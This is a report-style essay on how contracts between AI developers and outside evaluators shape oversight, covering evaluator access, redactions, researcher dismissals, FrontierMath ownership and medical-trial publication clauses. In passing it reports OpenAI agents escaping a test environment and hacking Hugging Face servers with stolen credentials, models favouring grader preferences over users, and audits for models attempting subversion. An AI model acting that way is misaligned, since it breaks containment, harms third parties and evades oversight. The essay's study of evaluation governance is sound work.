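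Apollo Research's earlier joint research with OpenAI includes unflattering results. One project showed that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users ask for or what OpenAI's leaders say they want. OpenAI is evidently willing to co-author some criticism of its models, but co-authorship gave it more control than it should have over an independent assessment.

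#### METR and Goodfire at OpenAI

OpenAI has said that it and METR "intend" to carry out METR's work. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, METR would look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors had missed. It could take samples of the model at different stages of training, along with transcripts and monitoring records. METR would set its own priorities within the run. OpenAI chose the run, but it is hard to accuse OpenAI of offering an easy case because it chose its largest. The two also have a preliminary agreement for METR to test OpenAI's monitors, after a similar exercise earlier in the year.

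Goodfire, by contrast, will use its own software to study what happens inside models as they train, mainly so that OpenAI's researchers can make safety improvements, and it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A company that might one day sell itself to the developer it assesses has a conflict of interest that a nonprofit does not, although the refusal could be a sign of independence. Goodfire's publications are probably better treated as useful research than as an audit.

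#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic compares the six METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Their access is similar, but bank examiners enter under legal powers, while METR is there by invitation. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. It says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

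Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but it gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish. Another group negotiating with Anthropic therefore may not get METR's terms, although it can cite them as proof that the company can accept an agreement without a veto.

### METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed public example of how confidentiality terms work once an evaluator is working inside a company. The assessment estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed employees about 15 times, and studied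 internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

One basis for this estimate was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR said this lower figure might be because the earlier scores of Anthropic's models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR also guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps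 80%.

Readers can see the headline estimate and much of its uncertainty, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. This matters a lot because the plausible answers range from "barely faster" to "three times as fast". A reader who finds 1.4 more convincing than 1.9 cannot tell whether the redacted evidence should change their mind.

METR had negotiated some protection against this problem. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This table and descriptions elsewhere in the text give readers a rough idea of what is missing. METR says they cover every redaction important to its conclusions, though it found some hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

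Anthropic said it made the redactions because the evidence could help other developers. This is plausible, since evidence of how AI accelerates research would help a competitor copy the methods. The redactions also made it harder for outsiders to challenge Anthropic's account of its own progress, whether or not the company intended this.

The size of the redactions is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of them in October as narrow. METR says that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information" for this assessment, which is about as broad as such a right can be. METR began the work two months before Anthropic announced its new terms, so an older arrangement may have applied. Anthropic may also have meant that it would use a broad right sparingly, but that protects an evaluator less than a narrow right would.

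Even so, METR was able to publish a criticism based on confidential material. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

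Using the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was accurate on its own central estimate, but it left out the doubt the company had expressed in private. METR could see this only because it had agreed to confidentiality terms, and the public would not have learned of it if Anthropic had redacted the comparison. Leaving the comparison in is better evidence of Anthropic's restraint than approving the headline estimate, because the criticism was about the company's candour.

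For its earlier Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public version after the companies had approved which non-public information it could disclose. Under that procedure, a fact stayed secret until a company agreed to release it, whereas under a redaction right METR can publish a fact unless the company removes it. A developer can hide the same information either way, but a redaction right requires it to identify each passage it wants removed, and readers can learn that it did so if the contract allows.

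### Whether OpenAI kept its promise of employee-like access

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Critics argue that the November agreements fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. She argued that employees help evaluators see what they are missing.

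Under Apollo's rule, if an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a safety concern would know that OpenAI would hear about the contact. Some would probably keep quiet, so Apollo might never learn which records to request.

OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can seek official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Neither OpenAI nor Ahmad claimed in these replies that the assessors can move around the company as employees do, and Transluce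 states that its access is "not comparable" to that.

Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible groups and gave them valuable questions without being forced to. But he notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments companies signed in late September, and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September. He hopes the pilots will lead to fuller access later.

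The critics are right that the terms don't match the pledge, but some restrictions may still be reasonable. A company's chat system also contains legal advice, customers' details and employees' medical information, and few developers would open all of it to outsiders in a first trial. OpenAI could address much of this confidentiality concern by letting assessors search selected channels or submit search terms for its staff to run.

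Limits on access favour the developer. OpenAI and Apollo have built their pilot around four claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo could disprove this claim with a single clear example, but would have to see nearly all the internal use to confirm it. With less access, Apollo is more likely to miss an example, and a report that it found none could still sound reassuring.

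EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. As a result, Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions. Researchers at Nightingale also thought the limits could prevent a definitive finding. Apollo's right to list the questions it could not assess will be valuable because, without that list, readers could easily mistake an inconclusive result for a clean one.

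### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

An evaluator's NDA does not protect employees who talk to the evaluator, because they have their own confidentiality duties to the company. Those duties became important in a dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026.

In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

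OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three people it dismissed "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not say what the information was or what each person had done with it.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, and said he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI systems. According to a letter the three published, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. The three also wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from speaking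 openly about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside monitors.

The two accounts differ more about the motive than about the facts. Korbak could have been authorised to talk to METR and still have shared something that OpenAI's policies did not allow. Or OpenAI could have applied a vague policy strictly to someone whose views it found inconvenient. The public statements do not show which happened. Only Korbak's account, as reported, links a dismissal directly to METR, so it would be wrong to say that OpenAI fired all three for sharing information with an evaluator.

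Whatever the truth, the dismissals could make evaluations less informative, because an employee who reads that a colleague lost his job over his communications with METR has a strong reason to say less to the next evaluator, even when a manager has arranged the meeting. The evaluator might never notice, because an employee who withholds a worry can sound much like one who has none.

OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo could reduce that risk, because an employee on an approved list has clearer permission to talk than one who has to infer it from their job description. There is no evidence that OpenAI introduced the list because of the dismissals. The list also lets OpenAI influence whom Apollo hears from. An evaluator could ask the developer to tell employees in writing which subjects they may discuss and to promise not to punish anyone who answers questions within those limits. The promise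 should also cover honest mistakes, since an engineer cannot consult a lawyer before each answer in an interview.

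## Ownership of results, inventions and test questions

Ownership terms determine who may use and share the material behind a paper, such as data, code, test questions and inventions. Even if confidentiality terms allow a researcher to publish an unfavourable paper in full, a developer that owns this material can refuse to give other researchers what they need to check it. The best-documented example is FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI commissioned from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute.

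### What an intellectual property clause covers

An intellectual property clause usually separates what each side brought to the project ("background") from what the project creates ("foreground"). If a developer pays a university lab to study deception, the lab's existing testing software and the developer's model are background. The new test questions, transcripts and scores are foreground, along with any deception detector the lab builds.

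The lab should list its background in the contract before it starts work. Otherwise, if the lab improves its software during the project, the developer could argue that the new version is foreground. The lab might then need permission to use its own tool on a rival developer's model.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Terms Sheet*, which summarises its terms for company sponsors, sorts foreground by whether the university, the company or both developed it. The university owns what it alone develops and says it cannot do work for hire, under which whoever pays for a work owns it from the start.

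The effect of joint ownership depends on the contract's terms. According to guidance on industry-sponsored research from the National Academies Press, both owners can use and license joint property without the other's permission unless they have agreed otherwise. That default would help a lab with a result unfavourable to the developer, because the lab could pass jointly owned test questions to another group over the developer's objection. A clause requiring both owners' consent would give the developer a veto, and a confidentiality clause could have the same effect. Default rules also differ between countries, so the lab should have its right to share written into the contract.

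A sponsor that does not own the results may get a licence, which is permission to use them, or an option, which is a right to seek a licence within a set period. An exclusive licence to sell an invention rarely affects a safety finding. An exclusive licence to data or test questions "for all purposes" gives the sponsor almost as much control as ownership, because the university could no longer give them to anyone else. The National Academies Press guidance mentions retaining the right to sublicense to investigators for research and teaching. A lab should ask for that right to cover data and code as well as patents.

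Small differences in wording can decide who owns an invention. A researcher who "agrees to assign" future inventions promises to transfer them later, while one who "hereby assigns" them may give them up automatically. In *Stanford v. Roche*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2011, a Stanford researcher had signed the first wording with his university and the second in a visitor's form at a company. Stanford's patent claim failed because the company's form took precedence. A student about to visit a developer should show any form to the university's contracts office before signing it.

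Labs that only use a developer's API are in a better position. Under OpenAI's standard agreement, customers keep their rights in what they send to a model. They also own the output, according to the wording reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, and OpenAI "hereby assigns" them any rights it has in that output. OpenAI keeps all rights in its services. A lab on free credits can therefore own its transcripts, although OpenAI still limits their use for training other models. The clause settles ownership only between the customer and OpenAI, and ConductAtlas notes that the law on who owns AI-generated material is unsettled in several countries.

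Some funders require recipients to release code or data under an open licence. This protects unfavourable findings well, because a funder cannot easily withdraw material that thousands of people may already have copied. But it can ruin a benchmark if developers then train models on the released questions. A lab can ask for permission to release its code and a sample of the questions while withholding the rest. It should also check the licences of any software it builds on, since some require derived works to be open too, which would prevent the lab from promising the developer exclusive rights.

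### Feedback clauses

A feedback clause lets the developer freely use what a researcher tells it about its products. OpenAI's early access terms included one. Developers want these clauses because many users may suggest the same fix, and engineers cannot check who owns the idea each time they repair something.

A feedback clause can make researchers' findings harder to reproduce, even though it does not by itself stop them from publishing what they reported to the developer. Suppose a lab sends a developer 400 prompts that make a model give dangerous advice. The developer trains the model to refuse those prompts, and readers who try them after the paper appears get only refusals. The developer can truthfully say that the prompts no longer work, even if slightly different ones still do.

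A lab can guard against this by reporting a sample of the prompts and withholding the rest to test whether the repair works more generally. It should record the model version and the date of each test. It can also ask the developer to define feedback as suggestions about the product, so that the clause does not cover unpublished results, test sets or the lab's software.

### Ownership under each form of support

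The table shows the usual arrangements, which a particular contract can change.

| Support | Usual owner of the results | What the developer usually gets | Can the developer withhold data or questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted gift | The university or its researchers | No rights | No |
| Grant | The recipient | Reports, and sometimes a licence or a promise of open release | Only if the award letter gives it that power |
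| Sponsored research | The university, for what its staff develop alone | A licence or an option on inventions | Sometimes, through an exclusive licence, joint ownership or confidentiality |
| Commissioned work | The developer | Everything the contract lists as a deliverable | Yes, unless the author keeps a right to share |

A "grant" letter that lists deliverables and assigns them to the developer is a contract for commissioned work. A developer can get much of what it wants without ownership, as Anthropic did through the training licence in its February 2026 rules for science credits.

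Under US copyright law, freelance authors generally own what they write until they sign it away. But the law lists "a test" and "answer material for a test" among the few kinds of commissioned work that the customer can own from the start, if both sides sign a document saying so. An AI benchmark could well qualify, though Congress probably had school exams in mind.

Developers have published few agreements that show how they apply these rules to universities. OpenAI's contract with the trustees of California State University is public, but the university is buying a service, so it is a poor guide to what OpenAI would ask of a university it funds. Amazon publishes rules for its Nova AI Challenge, in which ten university teams either build coding assistants or attack them. Students on the attacking teams have particular reason to check the ownership terms, because their successful attacks are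 research results that a sponsor would also want to use.

### What OpenAI's contract for FrontierMath allowed

In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a math benchmark with problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved 25.2% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became public the same day, in a footnote to a revised version of Epoch AI's paper.

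In January 2025, a contractor complained online that Epoch AI had not told contributors about its funding from OpenAI. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and, according to Fortune (2025), said that OpenAI's contract had prevented the institute from disclosing the funding earlier.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then described the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 questions and owned them all. It could see the questions and their solutions, except for the solutions to a 50-question holdout set that Epoch AI was still finishing. The table, based on Epoch AI's own account, lists what the contract restricted and what the institute was free to do.

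| Action | Was Epoch AI free to do it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Test any company's model and publish the score | Yes | Epoch AI has published many scores, including low ones for OpenAI |
| Give the questions and answers to others | Only with OpenAI's written permission | Most of the questions remain private |
| Name OpenAI publicly as the sponsor | Only with OpenAI's permission | Epoch AI asked before the November launch and got permission shortly before the o3 announcement |
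| Tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor | Yes | Many contributors did not know |

Besiroglu's first explanation was incomplete. The contract kept OpenAI's name out of public statements, but Epoch AI could have told every mathematician that an AI company was paying. Anyone unwilling to help such a company could then have declined without knowing which one it was. Epoch AI accepts that it should have informed contributors more systematically.

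The institute could also have delayed the launch until OpenAI agreed to be named. Instead, for about six weeks, readers could not have known that the test was funded by a company whose models it would evaluate. The December footnote thanked OpenAI for its "support" but did not mention that the company owned the questions and had access to the answers. In its later statement, Epoch AI does not attribute that omission to the contract.

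OpenAI had an ordinary reason to want ownership, since it had provided money and technical expertise after Epoch AI approached several possible funders. Keeping the questions secret protects a benchmark from models that train on it, but that is a reason to withhold them from every developer, including OpenAI. It is less clear why OpenAI kept its name secret, and Epoch AI does not give a reason.

### The promise not to train on the questions

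Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use the questions to train its models. Like OpenAI's informal understanding with METR, this promise was weaker than a written term. It is not public whether the written contract had an "entire agreement" clause that could override the promise.

The promise also covered only training on the questions. A developer can still run a benchmark on dozens of experimental versions of a model and keep the methods that score best. Over time, the scores may rise faster than the model's general ability. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath to guide o3's development, but outsiders could not check this without the company's internal records. A stronger contract would have put the promise in writing and limited how often OpenAI could run the test during development.

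Epoch AI's main safeguard was the holdout set. If a model does much better on questions whose answers its developer has seen than on equally hard held-out ones, the developer may have trained on the answers. In January 2025, though, Besiroglu wrote as if the set already existed, while Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said the institute was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately but said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had run its own test.

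In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer called the planned holdout an illusion because OpenAI would own and see the 50 questions and could pay other mathematicians to solve them. No rival had the same advantage, because Epoch AI could not show the questions to other companies without OpenAI's permission. Romer rejected Glazer's view that OpenAI had no incentive to lie, arguing that a technology company can benefit from a lie that lasts long enough to win a market. He also predicted that OpenAI would not let Epoch AI assess o3 independently.

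Romer was right that withholding only the answers is weak protection against deliberate cheating. It still helps against carelessness, such as solutions accidentally ending up in a large training dataset, and if a developer paid experts to solve the questions, those experts would know about it. His prediction about o3 was wrong. Epoch AI tested the model a few months later and published a score well below OpenAI's.

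Epoch AI arranged a better holdout for Tier 4, a later set of 50 harder problems that OpenAI also commissioned, by withholding 20 of them completely, including the questions. This protection is imperfect, because testing a closed model means sending the questions to its developer's servers. Epoch AI ran one DeepSeek model through another company's servers "for data security", which was possible only because the model was available to download.

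Two Epoch AI reports from early 2026, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, compare OpenAI's scores on the two kinds of problem.

| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where Epoch AI held them out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

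On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen. Cheating would have produced the opposite result, but the held-out problems may just have been easier. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 percentage points better on the problems for which OpenAI had the solutions. Epoch AI notes that this gap is not statistically significant, but a holdout of 53 problems is too small to rule out much. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval of about −5 to 25 points. The results are therefore reassuring about Tier 4 but inconclusive about Tiers 1–3, where OpenAI also had the text of the held-out questions.

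### Why outsiders could not settle the dispute over o3's score

Epoch AI published its own o3 result on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). It put the score at about 10% (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*). Epoch AI's contractual right to publish evaluations held even though the finding was awkward for OpenAI and Epoch AI had obtained it with questions that OpenAI owned.

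The lower score did not prove that OpenAI had cheated or misreported its own test. OpenAI said it had tuned o3 for speed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software or let the model compute for longer. The two organisations also used different sets of questions, 180 in OpenAI's test and 290 in Epoch AI's.

A university group with all the questions could have investigated some of these explanations by running the public model on both sets with different amounts of computing. But only OpenAI and Epoch AI had the questions, so everyone else had to choose between the two published scores or accept that both might be right. Ownership of the questions did not prevent the unfavourable score from being published, but it limited who could investigate what the score meant.

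The same limit applied to OpenAI's competitors. In 2025, xAI paid Epoch AI to test its Grok 4 model on FrontierMath. Epoch AI signed no NDA, kept full editorial independence and reported that Grok 4 solved 2% of Tier 4. Eight of the 48 attempts had technical errors, which Epoch AI generally counted as failures. To argue that particular questions were faulty, xAI would have needed OpenAI's permission to obtain them from Epoch AI.

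In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* introduced a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338. By then, researchers had been citing scores from the older version for well over a year.

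Ownership only partly explains why the errors lasted so long. Checking one of these problems can take an expert days, and publishing them all would have let developers train on them. But a contract could have allowed a few outside mathematicians to check the whole set in confidence before anyone relied on the scores. Evaluators who write safety tests face a similar risk. A developer that dislikes a result can blame faulty questions, and readers cannot judge the complaint without seeing the questions.

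### Who owns FrontierMath now

OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the original benchmark, as Epoch AI states beside the scores. The public can see 12 of the 338 problems. Epoch AI changed the arrangement for its next benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of questions that mathematicians have not yet solved. According to its *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI developed this benchmark independently and is its sole owner.

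Epoch AI lets anyone buy access to the programs that check the answers. OpenAI was the only buyer when the benchmark launched in July 2026. OpenAI therefore still helps pay for the work and still has access that its rivals lack, though they can buy it too. Epoch AI also decides what to share.

Epoch AI has also changed what it discloses. When it invited mathematicians to a 2025 meeting to finish Tier 4, it named OpenAI on the event's website and told them about the company's access to the data. *Our funding* now lists the institute's paid work for companies, including an audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI in 2026, and commits it to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. The page gives amounts for large donations but not for most commercial work, and may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Readers can see that OpenAI is a repeat customer but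 not how much Epoch AI depends on it. Large donations, including $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, suggest the institute could afford to lose OpenAI's business.

Other recent mathematics benchmarks avoid the ownership problem by publishing everything. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) put 68 unsolved conjectures and its testing software online. A program checks each proof, so there is no answer key to protect, and anyone can repeat the test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other systems scored zero. First Proof (2026) uses ten new research problems in each round, then publishes the questions, solutions, referees' reports and system logs. The organisers therefore need new problems for every round. Grading also takes work, and 30 expert reviewers met for two days to grade the October round.

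Neither method suits every safety test. A question about making a pathogen more contagious may be too dangerous to publish, and a test of whether a model hides its mistakes may stop working once the model has been trained on text about it. Someone must keep such questions secret, but it need not be the developer whose model is being tested. An evaluator can ask to keep ownership and license some of the questions to the developer. If the developer insists on ownership, the evaluator can ask to deposit a full copy with a university or government institute that has permission to rerun the test and publish its own score.

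## Evidence on whether contract terms change what gets published

Medicine has the best evidence on restrictive publication clauses, because researchers there have been counting them since the early 2000s and have found them very common. Much less is known about how often companies invoke them, and hardly anyone has tested whether they alter findings. In AI, the most direct evidence is METR's account of what it left out of its own report.

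### Separating the clause from the money

A company can influence research without any contract clause, because it picks the question and the researchers, and the researchers may hope for another grant. Comparing company-funded and publicly funded studies therefore cannot isolate the effect of a publication clause. Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, cite earlier work showing that industry-sponsored clinical trials are less likely to be published than others, but this finding concerns sponsorship as a whole.

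To isolate the effect of an approval right, a study would have to compare what happened to unwelcome results in similar projects with similar funders, some with that right and some without it. None of the studies below did this, although Kasenda and colleagues published enough data for a rough check.

### How common the clauses are

Medical researchers can count how often sponsors restrict publication because ethics committees approve and keep the written plan, or protocol, for each trial on patients. *Constraints on publication rights in industry-initiated clinical trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) covers 44 protocols from company-initiated trials that Danish committees approved in 1994–95. In 22 of them, the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. Another 18 had other constraints, such as a right to see the manuscript first. None of the published trial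 reports mentioned these terms.

The protocols also gave sponsors indirect ways to delay a paper. A sponsor that disagreed with the researchers' analysis could demand a new one. It could also say there was no money for the analysis, or that the analysis had to wait for patent protection. In 16 trials the sponsor could see the data as they came in, and in 16 others it could stop the trial at any time for any reason.

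Health Care Renewal's *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006), a blog post about the study by Gøtzsche and colleagues, reports that the share of protocols with sponsor ownership or approval rose from 50% in the older sample to 61% in a second sample from 2004. The post also notes that the older sample included only trials that had led to a publication, so its 44 trials could not include any that a sponsor had used its power to suppress completely.

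Kasenda and colleagues used a much larger sample of 647 protocols, all for trials with some company involvement. Six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved them between 2000 and 2003. Of the 647 protocols, 456 mentioned a publication agreement, and 393 let the company review or forbid publication, which is 86% of those with an agreement but only 61% of the full sample.

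The 86% figure also includes rights to review and comment, not only vetoes. Kasenda and colleagues had planned to count approval rights separately, but the wording was so ambiguous that they merged the two categories. Twelve trained investigators could not reliably tell from a protocol whether the company had the final say, which suggests that many of the academics working under these terms could not tell either.

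Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, examined a newer sample of 42 Danish trials, approved in 2012–13. The sponsor could review publications in 30 trials and delay them in 21. In 13 trials, the investigators had to comply with the sponsor's comments, which amounts to giving the sponsor a right of approval.

| Study | Sample | Strongest powers | Any constraint |
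|---|---|---|---|
| Gøtzsche and colleagues | 44 protocols, 1994–95 | Ownership of data or approval of the manuscript: 50% | 91% |
| Gøtzsche and colleagues | 44 protocols, 2004 | Ownership of data or approval of the manuscript: 61% | 93% |
| Kasenda and colleagues | 456 protocols that mentioned an agreement, 2000–03 | Not counted separately | 86% |
| Paludan-Müller and colleagues | 42 trials, 2012–13 | Binding comments: 31% | 71% |

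The share falls to 71% in the last row mostly because the sample includes ten trials that companies only partly supported, and just one of those had an explicit constraint. Of the 32 trials that companies fully sponsored, 29 (91%) had one, the same share as in 1994–95. Gøtzsche worked on both Danish studies, so the second is not an entirely independent check on the first. Paludan-Müller and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents, which prevented them from sharing their detailed data.

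A protocol does not always match the final contract. Some protocols mentioned separate agreements that neither Gøtzsche and colleagues nor Kasenda and colleagues could see, and a university may have negotiated a clause away after the ethics committee filed the protocol.

In 2004, Mello, Clarridge and Studdert approached 122 US medical schools about the terms they would accept in a clinical-trial contract, and 107 took part. They published the results in 2005 as *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry*. Kasenda and colleagues report that about 85% of the schools said they would not approve a clause that let the sponsor revise the manuscript or decide whether to publish.

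Those answers don't necessarily contradict the protocols. The 86% in the European and Canadian protocols includes both vetoes and rights to review, and a school that refuses every veto may still accept a right to review. The survey also recorded what administrators said they would sign, not what they had signed.

The schools agreed much less about less direct forms of control. Half would let the sponsor draft the manuscript, and 40% would not. Only 24% would let the sponsor insert its own statistical analyses, while 47% would not and 29% were unsure. More schools would accept a ban on sharing data with third parties after the trial (41%) than would refuse one (34%). A university contracts office negotiating for a lab may therefore reject an outright sponsor veto but still accept a clause that stops outsiders from checking the lab's results.

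Few contracts guaranteed authors access to all of a trial's data either. A Duke University team surveyed 108 US medical schools for a study published in 2002. According to Duke Health, the median school reported that only 1% of its agreements gave authors in multicentre studies independent access to all the trial's data. Most agreements did guarantee access to the data from a school's own patients.

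### How often companies use them

Even when a clause is written into a contract, its use may leave no record. If a professor drops a paper after a phone call from the sponsor, nothing is published, and the professor may be bound by confidentiality. The known cases come mainly from disputes that became public and from documents that universities had to release.

One of the disputes reached the courts in 2000, when the drug company Immune Response brought a $7 million legal action against the University of California, San Francisco, after researchers there published negative results from a trial of Remune, the company's experimental AIDS vaccine. The company had wanted to include its own statistical analyses in the paper. When the researchers refused, it demanded that they not publish and withheld some of the data. The case ended only after the university filed a counterclaim arguing that the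 contract allowed the researchers to publish.

The contract in that case helped the researchers. Immune Response could not stop the paper, but it could make the paper less complete by withholding data the researchers needed. An AI developer that controls the logs of an evaluation could do the same.

Lawsuits are rare, but smaller disagreements may not be. In the survey by Mello and colleagues, 17% of administrators reported at least one dispute with a sponsor in the previous year over control of data or access to it, and 75% reported one over payment. The survey did not establish how many of the data disputes involved an unfavourable result.

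Coca-Cola's contracts give more detail on how a company uses its powers when nobody sues. *Always read the small print* (Steele, Ruskin and colleagues, 2019) drew on 129 freedom of information requests that U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group, sent to public bodies in five countries between 2015 and 2018. The requests produced 87,013 pages, which contained only five research agreements, with four universities in the US and Canada.

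Coca-Cola had publicly promised that it had no right to prevent publication, and the publication clauses mostly fit that promise. The company could comment on drafts, but researchers could reject any comments that didn't concern confidential information. One agreement let the company delay a paper by up to 120 days to protect a patent or other proprietary interests.

The termination clauses were much stronger. Coca-Cola could end at least some of the studies early without giving a reason, in one case on 15 days' notice. A 2012 contract with Louisiana State University, for a study of drinks during exercise in the heat, required the researchers to stop work immediately upon termination, return all copies of the sponsor's data and hand over their unfinished work. A company with those rights has little need for a veto, because it can stop a study before there is a paper to review.

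Steele and colleagues found no evidence in the emails that Coca-Cola had used these powers to suppress a result. They found one terminated programme, at the University of South Carolina, where a researcher wrote that the company had not been in touch for several months and seemed to have dropped the project. Nothing linked that decision to unfavourable findings. Companies often drop projects for ordinary reasons, such as a new budget or a new manager, but when a clause lets them do so without giving a reason, outsiders cannot distinguish these cases from an attempt to suppress findings.

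Five contracts are too few to show how Coca-Cola usually behaves. Some public bodies redacted documents or did not reply, and the authors suspect that the worst contracts were the most likely to stay hidden. One of the authors helps run U.S. Right to Know, which campaigns on the food industry. Coca-Cola told The BMJ (2019) that it expected the research it funds to follow its published principles, including the one on publication.

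The emails also show that a researcher can get a bad clause removed. Coca-Cola's draft for the University of Toronto gave the company the right to "review and approve (or reject) any communication" about the grant or the related work. Professor John Sievenpiper objected that this was "very restrictive for being an 'unrestricted grant'". After much correspondence, the company replaced that right with a duty to consult each other in good faith. Sievenpiper had an existing relationship with Coca-Cola, so a researcher without one might have had less success.

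### Whether the clauses alter findings

If companies often used their powers to suppress results, trials with restrictive clauses should be published less often than trials without them. Kasenda and colleagues did not test this, but their data allow a rough comparison. They searched for papers up to April 2013, about ten years after the committees approved the last trial.

| Publication terms in the protocol | Trials | Published | Share |
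|---|---|---|---|
| Company could review or forbid publication | 393 | 240 | 61% |
| No constraints | 39 | 28 | 72% |
| No agreement mentioned, or terms in a separate document | 215 | 120 | 56% |

The publication rate was 11 percentage points lower for constrained trials than for unconstrained ones, but only 39 trials were unconstrained. A simple calculation puts the 95% confidence interval for the difference at roughly 26 points lower to 4 points higher, so there could be no effect or a large one. A large effect looks less likely given the last row, where trials with no known terms were published least often, though some of them probably had restrictive contracts that the protocol didn't mention.

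The groups also differed in sponsorship, with companies sponsoring nearly all the constrained trials and academic investigators sponsoring most of the unconstrained ones. A count of papers can detect only complete suppression, so it would miss a paper that appeared two years late or played down a side effect. Kasenda and colleagues did not ask the investigators whether sponsors had interfered, and they say they cannot estimate how far the agreements delayed, prevented or changed publications.

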